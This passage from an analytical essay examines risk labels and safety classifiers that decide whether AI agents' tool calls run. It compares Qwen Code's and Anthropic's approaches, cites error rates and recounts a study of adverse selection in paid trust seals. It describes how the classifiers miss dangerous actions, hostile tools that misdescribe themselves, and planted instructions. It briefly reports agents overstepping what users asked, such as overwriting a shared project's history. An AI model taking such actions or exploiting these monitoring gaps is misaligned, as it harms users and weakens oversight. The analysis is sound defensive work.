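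For MCP tools, the classifier by default receives the tool's name but not the call's arguments. According to Qwen Code, this keeps passwords and bulky content away from the classifier, which will block most such calls unless the user has written an `allow` rule. In practice, then, the user's rules decide whether most MCP tools can run. When the classifier allows a call, it relies on a name that the server's author chose, so `find_duplicates` would presumably be allowed more often than `delete_contacts`. A tool's author can opt in to sending the arguments too, but that leaves the author in control of part of the evidence.

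Anthropic's classifier also has two stages, but it receives more information. Its input includes the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so it can compare an action with what the user asked for. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations, which might make a bad action seem justified, and the results of earlier tool calls, which might contain planted instructions. Anthropic also published the classifier's error rates.

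| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous calls allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous calls allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% amounts to about nine actions, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. It also includes errors other than wrong risk labels. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one, it treated "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the history of a shared project. None of the three sets focuses on tools that misdescribe themselves, so the figures don't show how the classifier would handle `find_duplicates`.

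Even with these errors, a classifier can be cheaper than dialogs. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, ten of them harmful, and each dialog costs the user 10 cents. Asking about every call would cost $1,000, and a perfectly attentive user would stop all ten harmful ones. At Anthropic's published error rates, the classifier would block about 40 harmless calls and let 1.7 harmful ones through on average. If blocking a harmless call costs little, the classifier is cheaper as long as each harmful call does less than about $590 of damage. Real users are less attentive. Anthropic reports that they accept 93% of prompts, though most of those prompts may deserve approval. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

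Judging every call also keeps the label from going out of date, which can happen with an `allow` rule. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, ties each of its classifier's decisions to the exact calls under review and falls back to human review if a decision is missing or invalid. This catches a change in the arguments but not a change in a remote server's code, because the call would look the same.

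### What happened when websites paid for trust seals

An independent rater could examine servers more thoroughly than most hosts or operators can, but it needs revenue. TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites could display to visitors, and the sites it certified did no better than others in the P3P study. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with a seal were more trustworthy.

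Edelman compared TRUSTe's membership list with results from SiteAdvisor, an automated testing service, for about half a million of the most visited websites. SiteAdvisor gave each web form a fresh email address and counted the messages each address received. It also installed downloadable programs on virtual computers and scanned them for spyware. Edelman made the same comparison for BBBOnLine, a competing seal with a stricter review.

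| Sites | Number | Failed SiteAdvisor's tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal is a good sign only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. By these figures, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so a visitor should have trusted a site slightly less for displaying it. The same condition applies to a risk label for tools. A rater that works only from descriptions gives a hostile tool the same label as an honest tool with the same description, so the label can't help a host tell them apart.

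The TRUSTe result held up when Edelman controlled for traffic and type of domain, and when he compared only sites with forms or downloads, which can fail in more ways. One weakness is that SiteAdvisor didn't test compliance with TRUSTe's own rules, which set no limit on how much email a site could send. Another is that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. BBBOnLine's better result could be chance, since it rests on three failures.

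Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which the least deserving applicants are the most eager to apply. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year, relied mainly on applicants' own assessments, and had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. It earned a fee only when it approved a site. The share of untrustworthy members rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006, although Edelman had to judge the earlier members by their later behaviour.

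TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of these findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes before certification. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's numbers, because a review can turn some applicants away and still pass a group that is worse than average. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe also skipped more than 1,000 of the annual recertifications it had promised (FTC (2015) announced the final order). Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014) reports that TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, and that its chief executive called the problems isolated and said most reviews had taken place.

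The same selection would probably occur among MCP servers if their authors paid for ratings and a good rating removed dialogs. A thief would pay more for a lenient rating than an honest author would, because the thief gains whatever the tool can steal, while the honest author gains only a little convenience for users.

A rater is less likely to go easy on tool authors if the people who rely on the labels pay for them. PolicyLayer, for example, sells licences to teams that build its data into their own products. If a rater labels tools whether or not their authors apply, hostile authors also can't select themselves into the rated group. But the rater is still tempted to label many tools quickly, because customers can easily compare how many tools two catalogues cover but not how accurate the labels are. The quickest way to label a tool is to read its description.

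Edelman suggests making certifiers liable for negligent mistakes, but TRUSTe's terms barred users from relying on its certifications. A rater that promised to compensate users for a wrong read-only label would have a reason to look at the code, but it would rate far fewer tools. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the programme to new ones.

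### How much work is it to label every tool?

The registry census described earlier found 98,291 tools on the remote servers that answered. At ten minutes each, a person would need about 16,400 hours, or nine years of full-time work, to label them all once. A large company could afford that, and models could do much of the work for less. The permission manifests that models wrote for AgentBound cost about 17 cents each. Labour is therefore probably not the main obstacle. About half of all listed servers are available only remotely, and a rater who can't get their code has to rely on descriptions and tests from outside the server, even with unlimited time.

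Ratings also go out of date. MCP Trust Registry, a small service that grades servers, records when it scanned each one and treats a grade as stale after 90 days. In Bharti's data, 19.1% of registry entries changed in some way within 89 days, so a fair number of grades would be out of date before they expired. The service also distinguishes a recent signature on its grades from a recent scan, because a rater can put a new signature on an old result.

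An organisation has a much smaller job, because it only needs labels for tools it wants to exempt from dialogs. If it uses ten servers with eight tools each, labelling all 80 tools would take about 13 hours at the same speed. It can start with the few reading tools its agent calls most often, since those cause most of the needless dialogs, and let the host keep asking about everything else.
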